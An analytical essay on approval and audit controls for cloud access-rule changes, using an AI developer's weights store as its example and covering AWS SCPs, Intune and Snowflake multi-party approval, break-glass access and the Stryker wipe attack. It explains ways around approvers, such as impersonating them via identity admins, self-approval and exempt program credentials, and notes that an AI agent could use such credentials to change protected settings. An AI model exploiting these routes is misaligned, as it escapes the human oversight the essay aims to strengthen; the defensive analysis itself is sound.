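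*Manage AWS Organizations policies as code*, by Cavalcante and Pessoa de Queiroz, offers a template for a similar pipeline. Software checks the proposed policy and stops if it finds a problem. Otherwise, an approver gets a notification, optionally with an AI-written summary of the changes, and must approve them before they take effect. The summary could help someone who can't read policy code, but an approver who reads nothing else will miss any important change it leaves out.

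The template's sample delegation policy could let an administrator bypass the approver. It allows the member account that runs the pipeline to edit and detach SCPs and to turn the feature off, without restricting those actions to the pipeline's own role. An administrator of that account who could assign himself matching permissions could change the guardrails directly. A company that copies the sample should add an SCP that reserves those actions for the pipeline.

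A company can also require more approvals for changes to guardrails than for changes to other files. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a check for GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, that lets a company set how many people must approve a change to a given folder. It could require three for the guardrail folder and one elsewhere. The check reads its settings from the repository's default branch, which holds the accepted version of the files, so an edit that lowers the number presumably still needs the original number of approvals. The settings also control where Anthropic's model Claude may approve changes, and a company that wants people to approve changes to its guardrails would have to exclude that folder.

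### Finer rules and the people who review them

All of these arrangements assume that a reviewer can tell what an edit to a guardrail will do. Two recent changes affect how easily reviewers can do that. On September 19, 2025, AWS began allowing SCPs to use the full language of its ordinary access policies (AWS, 2025). Denials could already include conditions and name particular assets, as the one on the weights store does. The update let companies do the same in statements that allow actions, and write denials that cover everything except a named list.

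Some rules became clearer as a result. AWS's *Unlock new possibilities* gives the example of a company that wants its staff to use only Amazon's models on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The older policy blocked three other suppliers by name, and somebody had to update it whenever another unwanted supplier appeared. The new version uses one statement to block every model except Amazon's, and it still works when Bedrock adds more models.

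The same kind of exception is risky in a statement that allows actions. A policy that allows every action except five also allows any action AWS adds later, so its reviewer is approving actions that don't exist yet. AWS warns about this and recommends one broad allowance with specific denials. It is stricter about policies that delegate control of the guardrails. Since June 30, 2026, it has rejected new delegation policies that use these "everything except" elements, because they can grant management powers by accident. Existing policies with these elements still work, so a company that has one must find and rewrite it.

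In May 2026, AWS (2026) doubled both the number of SCPs that a company can attach at each point in the tree, from five to 10, and the maximum length of each, from 5,120 to 10,240 characters. The most text that can apply at one point therefore rose fourfold, from 25,600 characters to 102,400. An account directly under one unit is subject to SCPs at three points: the root, the unit and the account itself. A reviewer checking exactly what restricts the weights account could therefore have to read about 307,000 characters, the length of a short novel, though few companies will come near that. The old quota also caused problems. At Moeve, it forced unrelated controls into large combined policies that were hard to maintain. The higher limits can make review easier if a company uses them to write ten short policies with one purpose each.

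Software can do part of the reviewing. AWS has a tool that uses automated reasoning to check whether a new version of a policy is more permissive than the old one. A company could let one reviewer approve edits that only tighten a guardrail, and require extra signatures for edits that loosen it. Tightening can still lock people out, so it needs testing. But the tool compares the text of policies, so it doesn't detect when someone detaches a policy or moves the weights account from Research to a unit with weaker limits. Moeve sends its cloud team an alert for both kinds of change.

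### When a limit can replace an approver

A guardrail can replace approval when the right answer to a request is always no. The developer has no legitimate reason to let an outsider read the weights or to let the weights account leave the organization. An approver should reject every such request but might approve one by mistake, so blocking them automatically is safer and takes less work.

If some exceptions to a limit should be allowed, someone has to decide which ones. At Moeve, the standard SCPs may block a team from trying a new AWS service. The team then proposes a temporary exception, reviewers approve it, and the pipeline applies it to that team's account alone. The cloud team gets a daily reminder until the exception ends, so that nobody forgets to remove it. This is a good way to handle exceptions, but it is still an approval process, and Moeve has 150 SCPs, many more than a few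 fixed limits.

Moving the decision upward still helps, because fewer edits then need several approvals. Moeve's cloud team handles around 4,000 access requests a year, while the SCPs that set company-wide restrictions rarely change. Requiring three people to approve each SCP change would add little work. However, this requirement would protect everything under the SCPs only as well as the weakest way around it, whether that is an exempt role, the review pipeline or a login to the management account.

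AWS is trying out a new service, open to a limited number of customers, in which AWS sets the SCPs and the customer can't change them. Even a chief executive with every password in the company couldn't override such a limit. But the company also couldn't correct a bad limit, and it would depend on how AWS controls its own staff. The published limits protect AWS's default settings, so a developer that wanted the same protection for its weights would have to write the denials itself and choose who can change them.

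## The case for light approval and checking afterwards

Many engineers dislike blocking changes in advance because it delays good changes to prevent bad ones, and most changes are good. A limit that nobody in the company can correct is an extreme case of this. These engineers would have one colleague review a rule change, then put it into effect, tell other people at once, and undo it if it turned out to be wrong. They would require more approvals only where nobody could undo the damage.

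### Why most changes shouldn't wait

In a letter to shareholders, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos called reversible decisions "two-way doors" and argued that a "light-weight process" is enough for them. In a later letter, Amazon described making such decisions "quickly and locally" and taking more care over one-way doors, which are hard or impossible to reverse. The letters discuss business decisions in general, but most access-rule changes seem to be reversible too. For example, an administrator who gives a new hire the wrong payroll role can remove it with another edit.

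A distant approver may also understand the change less well than the people who asked for it. If the evaluation team wants its test program to read a folder of results, a teammate knows what the program does and which group should have access, while a committee of senior managers sees only a form. *Streamlining change approval*, from DORA, a Google research program on how organizations build and release software, recommends peer review for this reason, and warns that sending every change through the same process leaves reviewers too little time for the risky ones. DORA found no evidence that formal outside review went with fewer failed changes. But DORA defines a failed change as one that breaks a service, so this finding doesn't cover an exemption that opens the weights store to 40 people without breaking anything.

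Emergencies are harder to fit into an approval process. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had major outages on November 18 and December 5, 2025. The company admitted in *Code Orange* (2025) that its own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed and slowed both repairs. Only a handful of people could use its emergency routes. By the time its Code Orange program ended in April 2026, the company had built backup routes to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff had taken part in a drill. However, both outages began with configuration changes that reached the whole network within seconds, so they are evidence for rolling out changes more slowly as well as for speeding up repairs.

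A company can waive its approval rule in emergencies, but people stop taking a rule seriously if they see it waived every week. Strict rules can also push staff into unofficial channels that leave worse records. The security writer Schneier discusses this problem in *Laissez-Faire Access Control* and favors letting people take the access they need, then auditing the results.

### One change, step by step

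Suppose the administrator of the weights store wants to exempt four evaluators from filing requests. Under light approval, she writes the edit as a text file, and a teammate reads it and agrees to it. A rule change therefore needs two people, the same number as ordinary access.

Software then tests the edit before it takes effect. Netflix's ConsoleMe tool applies low-risk permission requests after automatically analyzing what they would allow, according to AWS's *Untangling multi-account management with ConsoleMe*. The developer's version might refuse any edit that gives more than ten people access to the weights, which would catch the mistake if the administrator picked the 40-person group.

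As soon as the edit takes effect, an alert goes to people who had no part in it. Google does something similar in emergencies. According to its *Binary Authorization for Borg*, an engineer who needs to run unreviewed software can override the usual check but has to give a justification. The system logs a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google's ordinary process is stricter, since even editing the policy that sets what software a service may run requires a code review.

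If a change to an access rule is checked afterwards, anyone who sees a problem can reverse it. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually, and its software rolls them back automatically if the network starts to show errors. Automatic rollback works well when a rule is too strict, because people get locked out and the errors show up. A rule that is too loose produces no errors, so somebody has to read the alert and recognize the mistake. Reversing the change also takes time. AWS warns that permission changes can take several seconds or longer to spread through its systems.

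The last step is a review with consequences. Barrett and colleagues describe Google teams reviewing the past week's emergency access at their regular meeting. Teammates can spot a colleague who keeps opening something unusual without needing it, even if the colleague has disguised it well. A central team at Google searches for outside attackers, because an intruder may do only one or two odd things in each department. Barrett and colleagues also warn that without a culture of careful auditing, these reviews can turn into rubber stamps, a complaint critics also make about prior approval.

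### Povey's optimistic access control

Povey (1999) set out a theory of this approach in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*. In his example, an employee with a deadline arrives early and finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration. She knows how to fix it but has no right to edit the file, and the administrator isn't there. Povey called actions like this fix "questionable", meaning that they may well be legitimate but need rights the user doesn't normally have. Ordinary access control is "pessimistic" and blocks them. An "optimistic" system allows them unless they fall into a forbidden "dangerous" category, and records what happened for an administrator to judge later.

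Povey assumed that users generally behave well, that they rarely need to exceed their rights, and that an administrator can repair any damage. He also set conditions for the system itself:

- It runs an action only if somebody has certified a second action that reverses it.
- It confirms who the user is and that the user may take that action.
- It writes enough to an append-only log (one that nobody can edit or erase) to reconstruct the action and undo it.
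- Only an administrator can decide which users may take which actions.

Under the last condition, the employee can fix the printer but can't change who may fix printers. Povey's optimistic approach therefore covers the use of access but leaves the power to set the rules with the people who usually hold it, so his paper is weaker support for light control of access-rule changes than it first appears.

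Povey still ran into the problem of rule changes when he built tudo, a prototype for the Unix operating system. A tudo user could loosen the permissions on an important file, and the administrator could later restore them. But Povey pointed out that the administrator could never be sure what the user had done in the meantime, and that the user could claim the change was an accident. As one remedy, he considered cancelling a user's whole session unless the user reversed every such change before it ended. That would rule out the evaluators' exemption, which is meant to outlast the session.

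Povey thought optimistic security was a better fit for health care, where people work together under time pressure, than for financial systems, which he thought should stay strict because of the risk of fraud. He also noted that it is unclear how to undo a user's sending something over a network. A thief would take the weights this way. As future work, he suggested requiring several people to request a questionable action before the system allowed it.

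### Break-glass access as the same idea

Break-glass access is optimistic access control for emergencies. The person on the spot decides that the situation justifies breaking the normal rule, and other people judge that decision afterwards.

Hospitals use light approval and later checking for patient records. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* describes a system for genetic information that warns staff outside an authorized group that they have no right to see a record. In an emergency they can open it anyway, knowing that they will have to justify themselves and face the consequences. Dekker's *Flexible Access Control for Dynamic Collaborative Environments* proposes dropping the immediate check altogether. Users would later give auditors a justification that a computer can verify.

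The hospital accepts some loss of privacy because a patient could die if a doctor is kept out. Reversibility doesn't justify its policy, since the hospital can't undo what happens when someone reads a record. NIST's catalogue of safeguards has an entry for such overrides, and the guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms* gives threats to human life or to an organization's critical work as examples. An engineer trying to undo a guardrail that has locked out the whole company might face a threat that serious, but an evaluator who has to wait an hour for the weights rarely will.

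*The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) rejects the usual argument that emergencies require a few powerful accounts with permanent access, citing a breach at Microsoft in which an attacker used such an account. It proposes an emergency account that has no permissions until several people approve a temporary grant, with an immediate alert to the security team. This is safer if an account is stolen, but it still requires prior approval, so it fails if the approvers are asleep or the approval system itself is broken.

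### Ten minutes, two outcomes

Suppose the administrator picks the 40-person group by mistake, the teammate misses it, and nobody has written a test for group size. The edit takes effect at 10:00. A security engineer reads the alert at 10:04, asks the administrator about it, and removes the line by 10:10. The developer has switched on read logging for the weights store, and the log shows no reads by the evaluators in those ten minutes. Three people have each spent a few minutes on the mistake.

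Under these conditions, checking afterwards takes much less time than approval. If the developer makes 1,000 rule changes a year and an extra approval delays each by half an hour, the delays add up to 500 hours. If ten of the changes are wrong and each takes an hour to find and reverse, correcting them takes ten hours.

Suppose an intruder already controls one evaluator's account and starts copying the weights at 10:02. If the weights take up one terabyte and the connection carries 25 gigabits a second, the copy takes five minutes and 20 seconds and finishes before 10:08. When the security engineer removes the line at 10:10, the policy returns to what it was at 9:59, but the intruder still has the weights.

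The administrator made the same edit both times, and the security engineer reversed it equally fast. Reversing the edit restored the rule in both cases, but it undid the harm only in the first. So the test of reversibility has to be about the harm that a change makes possible, and it involves a race:

time to notice + time to reverse < time until the harm is permanent

In the second version, the edit is undone after ten minutes, but the intruder has all the weights after a little over seven. A company can sometimes gain enough time by slowing the harm down. If the developer capped the connection at one gigabit a second, the copy would take more than two hours, and by 10:10 the intruder would have about 6 percent of the weights, which is probably of little use. But if the edit took effect at three in the morning and nobody read the alert until eight, the intruder could copy all the weights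 despite the cap.

### Who can turn off the alert

All of this depends on the alert arriving. If the administrator of the weights store also runs the alerting system, she can turn off the alert, add the exemption and turn the alert back on. The change could then go unnoticed for months, and light approval would amount to no approval if she could talk someone into a quick review. The developer Nickolas Sharp did something similar when he changed his employer's log retention policies after taking its data.

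In Povey's tudo, only an administrator could open the protected area that held the logs and the access policy. Because a user might fill the disk and leave no room for logging, tudo canceled a session and undid its changes when the log area was nearly full. Barrett and colleagues class the power to reduce logging as high risk even on systems whose data is open to the whole company.

Alerts about rule changes should go to people who can't edit the access rules, and switching off an alert should itself trigger an alert. If silencing the alerts takes two people, no one can make a hidden exemption alone. Light approval for most rule changes therefore depends on stronger protection for the rules about logs and alerts.

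### Keeping prior approval for harm that can't be undone

Defenders of light approval can accept the second version of the ten minutes and keep most of their position by requiring advance approval only for the few changes whose harm nobody can reverse. Google described a similar division in its infrastructure in June 2024, although it concerned the use of access more than changes to the rules. Staff work through tools that accept only certain commands. A safe command, such as listing how much capacity a service is using, can run without approval, while deleting data or shutting down a service needs a second person's approval.

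For its most security-critical services, Google requires another person's approval even in an emergency. The one exception is a lockout, when a person may gain access alone, using keys that Google stores offline in tamper-resistant hardware. The system records the whole session.

Anyone who gives this reply concedes that some emergencies can wait for a second person, and that an alert is a poor substitute for a refusal when the harm is permanent. Google also warns against relying on alerts because detecting malicious commands is "inherently reactive" and attackers can evade it. But those who give this reply don't concede that three people should have to agree, since one approver besides the requester can satisfy Google's rule. They would also keep light approval for the payroll group, the results folder and most other rules.

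The company now needs a list of the changes that require approval in advance. Like an approver list, this list needs protection, so it should include edits to itself and to the alerts.

Somebody also has to recognize irreversible changes beforehand, and they don't always look different from other changes. For example, adding a new employee to the evaluation group seems routine. But if a forgotten line in the weights store's policy gives that group access, the new employee can copy the weights right away.

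## Whether a second approver stops a determined administrator

Even people who favor light approval tend to accept a second approver for actions that cause irreversible harm, such as remotely erasing a company's computers. On March 11, 2026, attackers did this to Stryker, a US maker of surgical tools and hospital beds. They reportedly used Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, which has a command for wiping lost laptops.

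The attack disrupted Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and delayed some surgeries that needed personalized implants. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it materially affected the company's first-quarter earnings. A group called Handala claimed responsibility on a website that Iran's intelligence ministry controlled, according to the US Justice Department.

### What the attackers used

The fullest account of the method comes from one unnamed source in a report by the news site BleepingComputer, relayed in TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*. The source said the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account, used it to create a new Global Administrator (Microsoft's most powerful role), and then wiped almost 80,000 devices. The wiping lasted from 5:00 to 8:00 a.m. UTC, according to Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment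 wiped employee devices without malware*.

Reports differ on which account the attackers used first. In a later version, reposted by Fixed Intel, they started with the account of a Windows domain administrator, who runs a company's internal network. Both versions include the new Global Administrator, but the security company SOCRadar points out that Stryker has not publicly confirmed the sequence. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirms that the attack hit the company's internal Microsoft systems and that the attackers ran a malicious file to hide their activity, but it gives neither the type of account nor the number of devices.

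The reported sequence also has a gap. Microsoft lists assigning administrator roles among the powers of a Global Administrator, so an account that could only manage Intune presumably couldn't have created a Global Administrator. Either the stolen account had wider powers than its label suggests, or the attackers took a step that nobody has described.

The figure of over 200,000 devices comes from the attackers, who had a reason to exaggerate. Stryker has about 53,000 employees, so 80,000 devices would be about one and a half per employee and 200,000 would be nearly four. The lower figure is more plausible, though it depends on a single source.

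### CISA's advice and the objection to it

A week after the attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) urged companies to give administrators fewer powers, use phishing-resistant sign-in methods, and turn on Intune's approval feature. Its recommended policies require "a second administrative account's approval" for sensitive actions such as wiping devices and changing administrators' roles. Microsoft (2026) had made the same three recommendations days earlier. CISA had already covered the feature in *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025), published a year before the attack.

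The day after CISA's alert, McMurry (2026) objected in *CISA Got It Partially Right. Here's What They Missed* that an attacker with a Global Administrator's login could create a second account, make it an approver and approve their own request. McMurry estimated that this would delay the attacker by "maybe five minutes". McMurry's company sells threat intelligence, and McMurry repeats the attackers' device count as fact, but the objection doesn't depend on either.

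Reinhard (2026), in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune*, raised the same objection, writing that approval gives "zero protection" against a compromised Global Administrator, but also wrote that approval for wipes would have stopped the Stryker attack. If the reported sequence is right, the two statements can't both be true. Approval might have stopped the attackers while they had only the first account, but not after they had created a Global Administrator.

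Microsoft's documentation supports most of the objection. In Intune, even a Global Administrator needs a different administrator's approval. But Intune distinguishes administrators by their accounts, and the approver group is stored in Entra, Microsoft's identity provider. A Global Administrator can also reset any user's or administrator's password, so one person with that role can control both the account used to request a change and the one used to approve it.

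Companies can also require approval for changes to Intune's own roles, which blocks some ways of creating an approver. But Microsoft's list of the actions this protects doesn't include changing a group's membership or resetting a password in Entra.

The objection goes too far in one claim, Reinhard's statement that a Global Administrator could edit the approval policies directly. According to Reinhard (2026), in *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls*, changes to those policies always need approval. Microsoft has removed a similar shortcut from another product. It announced in *Enforce policy approval settings for admins* that from August 2024 Global Administrators could no longer override approval when assigning people to "access packages", which are bundles of permissions. A fix like this stops an administrator from skipping the approver, but not from impersonating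 the approver.

### Counting accounts and counting people

The same problem affects any approval scheme that relies on an identity provider to establish who the approvers are. Suppose the hypothetical AI developer has fixed every route in the earlier formula, so that it takes two people to read the weights, change the rule or edit the approver list. Let *i* be the number of people it takes to log in as an approver without that approver's help. The formula becomes:

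effective bar = min(*a*, *r*, *q*, *i* + 1)

The extra 1 is the requester, but the requester can also be the impostor. In that case the last term is *i*, and if one identity administrator can reset an approver's password and log in as that approver, the effective bar is one person. Adding approvers doesn't help if the same administrator can impersonate all of them.

Insiders sometimes turn on their fellow administrators. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) describes an engineer who locked the company's administrators out of its network in 2023. A $750,000 extortion demand followed, and the engineer was sentenced to 32 months in prison. An attacker who can lock out other administrators may also be able to take over their accounts, depending on how the company set up its logins.

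One remedy is to require approval before anyone becomes a top-level administrator. In *Hardening Intune*, Perez (2026) recommends that nobody permanently hold the Global Administrator role for managing Intune. Staff would request the role when they need it, a small group of senior security or IT leaders would approve the request, and the role would lapse after an hour. For Intune itself, Perez advises choosing approvers who don't do the day-to-day administration.

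This requires a second person's approval before an administrator gets the power to create approvers. It doesn't constrain what the administrator does during the hour, which is long enough to set up another account that outlasts it. Companies also keep emergency accounts outside the normal process. Perez suggests locking the security keys for these accounts in a safe, but anyone who can open the safe alone can become a Global Administrator without a second person.

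McMurry proposes an automatic cutoff that would end an account's sessions if the account wiped five or more devices within 15 minutes, regardless of approvals. The Stryker attackers reportedly wiped about 440 devices a minute, so they would have reached that limit in under a second. The cutoff would help much less if they had sent all the commands at once, and a top-level administrator might be able to turn it off first.

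### AWS's emailed code

AWS added its emailed one-time code to deal with this weakness. Administrators of its sign-in service, IAM Identity Center, could reset an approver's credentials or change where the approver's login was checked. Since February 2, 2026, anyone casting a vote has had to enter a six-digit code that AWS emails to the approver. The code lasts ten minutes and allows three attempts, so someone guessing has about three chances in a million per code.

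A password reset alone is therefore no longer enough to vote as somebody else. But the code is supposed to guard against Identity Center administrators, and AWS sends it to the address registered in Identity Center. AWS doesn't explain in its announcement what happens if an administrator changes that address.

Even if an administrator can't change the address where the approval code is sent, the approver's mailbox may be behind the same company login. An administrator who can reset that login can read the code. The code is a stronger obstacle if someone other than the identity administrator runs the email system, or if the mailbox requires a physical key that the identity administrator can't replace. It doesn't prevent the approver from approving a bad request.

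Snowflake's protections for approvers' accounts have a similar limit, because Snowflake can't control what administrators do inside a company's single sign-on system. If an approver logs in through that system, its administrators may be able to log in as the approver, unless Snowflake also checks a second factor that they can't reset.

An administrator might also get around the second approver by going to Snowflake's support staff. They can intervene through a formal ticket when every approver is unavailable or a bad policy has locked everyone out. A company needs a way to recover in these cases, but its approval scheme then also depends on how well Snowflake checks who is asking.

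### When the requester's own vote counts

By default, Snowflake lets a requester on the approver list approve their own request, so an administrator sometimes doesn't need to impersonate anyone. If a rule requires two approvals, an intruder who steals that requester's account can supply one of them. If the company turns off self-approval, the intruder needs two other people to approve the request.

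The default is worse when a company lowers the requirement to one approval, because a listed requester can then act alone. Kawabata (2026), in *[New Feature] Snowflake's Multi-party Approval is now generally available*, tried this setup in a test account, and the requester's command ran even though the requester had not voted. Kawabata cautioned that an earlier approval for the same command might still have been valid, so this may not be the product's normal behavior.

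Kawabata recommends turning self-approval off, requiring at least two approvals and choosing approvers who don't make the requests. Snowflake also recommends at least two approvals for every rule. The default may suit a company with only two administrators, since each can make changes with the other's agreement. But a company that expects "two approvals" to mean approval by two people other than the requester has to turn self-approval off.

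### Five approvers who are each wrong one time in ten

Now suppose all the approvers are real people using their own accounts. A dishonest administrator wants to exempt the 40 evaluators and needs approval from a list of five people. Each approver, independently of the others, agrees to 10 percent of bad requests, a figure used only for illustration.

Two approvers named in advance would both agree only 1 percent of the time. But if all five get the request, any two will do. The chance that at least two agree is one minus the chance that none or exactly one does:

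1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 1 − 0.590 − 0.328 ≈ 0.081

The request succeeds 8.1 percent of the time, eight times as often as with two named approvers. Requiring three approvals lowers the probability to 0.9 percent. A longer approver list makes it easier to find someone who is awake, but it also gives a dishonest requester more people to try.

The requester may also know which approvers are careless. Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests, and Microsoft advises people with urgent requests to contact an approver. Intune requires only one approval, so a requester can go to the colleague who asks the fewest questions. If that colleague approves half of all bad requests, the requester has a 50 percent chance of getting a bad request approved, however careful the other four are.

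Approvers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that the five approvers all make the same decision on half of all bad requests and decide independently on the other half. If each approver is still wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance that a bad request gets three approvals rises from 0.9 to 5.4 percent, while the chance that it gets two rises only from 8.1 to 9.1 percent. In this example, correlation removes most of the benefit of requiring a third approval.

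A shared manager can have a similar effect. Suppose the manager tells all five to agree to one bad request in 20, and they obey but otherwise decide independently as before. A bad request then gets at least two approvals 12.7 percent of the time and at least three 5.8 percent of the time. Even if the company required all five to agree, at least 5 percent of bad requests would be approved.

A veto helps more, as in Snowflake, where one rejection ends a request. If everyone who doesn't agree rejects the request, one that needs two approvals passes only when the first two people to answer both agree, which happens 1 percent of the time. But busy people often ignore requests. If only a third of those who don't agree reject the request and the others never answer, it passes 4.1 percent of the time, assuming replies arrive in random order.

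| How the five approvers behave | Two approvals needed | Three approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| They decide independently | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| They share one judgment on half of bad requests | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| A manager orders agreement to one bad request in 20 | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| One rejection ends the request, and all who don't agree reject | 1% | 0.1% |
| One rejection ends the request, but only a third of those who don't agree reject | 4.1% | 0.5% |

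The veto is also weaker when the approvers think alike. If two approvers' judgments are identical on half of bad requests and independent on the rest, a bad request that needs both approvals gets through 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if their judgments are always independent. A company may therefore gain more from one approver in another department, with a different manager and a habit of asking questions, than from a third approver on the same team.

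All these figures are for a single attempt. If the administrator sent ten bad requests, each with the independent 8.1 percent chance of getting two approvals, at least one would succeed 57 percent of the time. In practice, a rejected request should make the approvers more suspicious of the next one, but only if they can see that it was rejected.

### How carefully people read what they approve

In September 2022, Uber described an attacker who had a contractor's password and kept trying to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor a prompt asking for approval, and the contractor eventually accepted one. This was a login prompt, and only the contractor had to approve it, but the case shows that someone who refuses a request several times may still approve it later.

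People often don't read approval prompts. Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the screens that asked phone owners to approve an app's permissions during installation, and found that only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions. Professionals approving access to model weights have more at stake than phone owners installing an app, so they should pay more attention.

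Code review is a closer comparison because checking changes is part of the reviewer's job. Braz and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them experienced developers, to review code that contained a common security flaw. Sixty of them, or 41 percent, couldn't find it even after a warning that it was there. A line that gives a group permission to read the weights is easier to understand than a flaw in a program, but an approver may not know that the group has 40 members, or that a folder two levels up includes the weights store.

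In another experiment, with 150 participants, Braz and colleagues (2022) found that telling reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement. A company could similarly use its approval form to ask reviewers who would gain access to the weights and for how long, instead of just whether the change looks right.

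These studies suggest that an error rate of 10 percent may be too low for a request that someone has disguised. If each of five independent approvers had a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving it, at least two would approve it 47 percent of the time, and at least three 16 percent of the time. Requiring a third approval still helps at that error rate, but it is a poor substitute for making the request easier to understand.

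### A review that somebody went around

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by the AI company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's question, and that the change had "circumvented" the company's code review process for prompts.

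xAI promised to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. It also said that it would publish Grok's prompts and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock. It didn't name the person responsible or explain how they got around the review.

The change was to a model's instructions, which affect what it says, but the same thing can happen to access rules. If a company's policy requires a second reviewer but the software accepts a change without one, *r* is still one, however careful the reviewers are.

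### Which misusers a second approver stops

A second approver is most useful against someone who controls one administrator account and has no power over the others. An intruder who steals the login of the weights store's administrator would have to deceive a colleague to exempt the evaluators. An insider with the same powers would have to do the same, and make the request under their own name. Some will still succeed, but deceiving a colleague is much harder than editing a line alone. A second approver offers no protection against two people working together, and little against a boss whom every approver obeys.

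Whether a second approver can stop an AI agent depends largely on which login the agent uses. In March 2026 Microsoft described Intune's approval as covering actions taken through its programming interfaces, but in April Reinhard pointed out that it applied only when a person had signed in. A program using its own credentials could wipe devices without approval. Microsoft closed this gap in June, so these programs now have to wait for a human approver and can't approve requests themselves.

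Companies can still exempt particular programs from approval if a second administrator agrees, and Microsoft records each exemption in Intune's audit log. Reinhard thinks an exemption is often the more realistic choice for software that runs unattended, but warns that every exempt program is a way around approval. An AI agent with an exempt program's credentials could change a protected setting without approval, even if nobody meant the exemption to cover agents.

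A determined administrator who controls the identity provider can defeat most of these schemes alone. To prevent this, the developer has to require at least two people for any action that could create an approver or take over an approver's account, including the use of emergency accounts. Otherwise the second approver mainly delays the administrator and forces them to leave more traces, such as a new account or a password reset. Those traces are useful only if someone who can act quickly is watching for them. The Stryker attackers reportedly created a new Global Administrator and then wiped devices from 1 to 4 a.m. in Michigan, where the company has its headquarters.

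## What approval costs, and whether teams route around it

Requiring approval causes four main problems: requesters wait, approvers spend time reading requests, a team that loses too many members can no longer approve anything, and software that used to make changes by itself stops working. Approvers are sometimes unavailable because they are asleep, on holiday or have changed jobs. This affects honest administrators more than dishonest ones, because honest administrators file nearly all the requests.

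### Waiting for two or three of five approvers

Take the same five approvers, and suppose that each has a 70 percent chance of being reachable before a request lapses, independently of the others. The chance that at least two can answer is one minus the chance that none or exactly one can:

1 − 0.3⁵ − 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ = 1 − 0.002 − 0.028 ≈ 0.969

If the company requires three approvals instead of two, good requests also lapse when exactly two approvers can answer. The chance of that is 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³, or 0.132, which leaves 83.7 percent of good requests going through. The share that lapse therefore rises from about 3 percent to about 16 percent.

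In return, fewer bad requests get through, because an approver who is away can't wrongly approve one. The earlier figures, 8.1 percent with two approvals and 0.9 percent with three, assumed that every approver answers. If each approver is instead reachable 70 percent of the time and then agrees to 10 percent of bad requests, each has a 7 percent chance of approving a bad request. A bad request then gets two approvals 4.2 percent of the time and three approvals 0.3 percent of the time.

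Suppose again that the developer makes 1,000 rule changes a year and ten of them are bad. With a third approver, about 130 more good requests lapse each year, and the company stops one more bad change roughly every two and a half years. For the payroll group, that benefit doesn't justify the delays. The weights store might have only 12 rule changes a year, so a third approval would hold up one or two of them, which is acceptable if a bad change could let somebody copy the model. A third approval is therefore easiest to justify for rules that change rarely and where a bad change could do serious harm.

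The requester can refile a request that lapses, so a lapse isn't a refusal. If a request stays open for two days and each approver has an independent 70 percent chance of approving it each day, three approvals arrive 99.4 percent of the time. The main drawback is then a day's delay, which is minor for a new hire's payroll role but serious if a bad rule has locked everyone out.

The calculation underestimates how many requests will lapse, because approvers tend to be away at the same time. If one request in ten arrives during a holiday that all five approvers take, at least 10 percent of requests will lapse no matter how many approvals the company requires.

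Requests can also wait when everybody is at work. Intune doesn't alert approvers to new requests, and it sends no email when somebody approves one, according to Plentics' *Intune Multi Admin Approval*, so an approved change can sit untouched until the requester checks. CISA lists delay among the risks of Intune's approval feature and advises companies to define a clear process to keep delays short.

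### Approvers' time, deadlock and broken automation

If a careful review takes ten minutes, requiring a third approval on 1,000 changes a year adds about 167 hours of reading. The total could be higher, because the software may notify all five approvers and more than three may read the request. AWS advises against multi-party approval where the risk doesn't justify the work of managing approval teams.

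A deadlock occurs when too few approvers remain to approve anything. Self-protection makes this worse. If a scheme needs three approvals out of five and three approvers leave the company, the remaining two can't approve a change to the weights store's policy or replacements for the people who left. Schemes that need everyone to agree are the most fragile. Snowflake's sample rule for encryption keys requires approval from all three listed administrators. If each is reachable 70 percent of the time, only 34 percent of requests would succeed within the window. Snowflake advises customers to have more than one top-level administrator to avoid deadlocks.

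Approval requirements break automation because a program can't get a person's approval for its request on its own. Many companies use outside software to install security updates on their employees' computers through Microsoft Intune. When Microsoft extended Intune's approval feature to programs that use their own credentials, those tools began to receive errors wherever an approval policy applied. According to Plentics, which sells such a tool, the changes these tools attempt sometimes fail without any visible warning. A company that turns on approval could therefore stop installing security updates without noticing.

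Exempting the tool gets the updates moving again, but it also opens the way around approval that Reinhard warned about.

### What DORA measured

The best-known figures on the burden of approval come from DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a survey of almost 1,000 people, most of them engineers or managers in the technology industry. Respondents reported how often their organizations released software, how long a change took to reach users, how long they took to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes caused a failure. DORA then sorted the respondents into four groups. In the lowest group, a change took between one and six months to reach users, and 46 to 60 percent of changes caused a failure. In the top group, a change took less than a day, and at most 15 percent caused a failure.

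Respondents whose organizations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group, but that group made up only 12 percent of the sample. If half of all respondents worked under such a process, about 17 percent of that half would be low performers, compared with 7 percent of the other half. Most respondents working under such a process would therefore still not be low performers.

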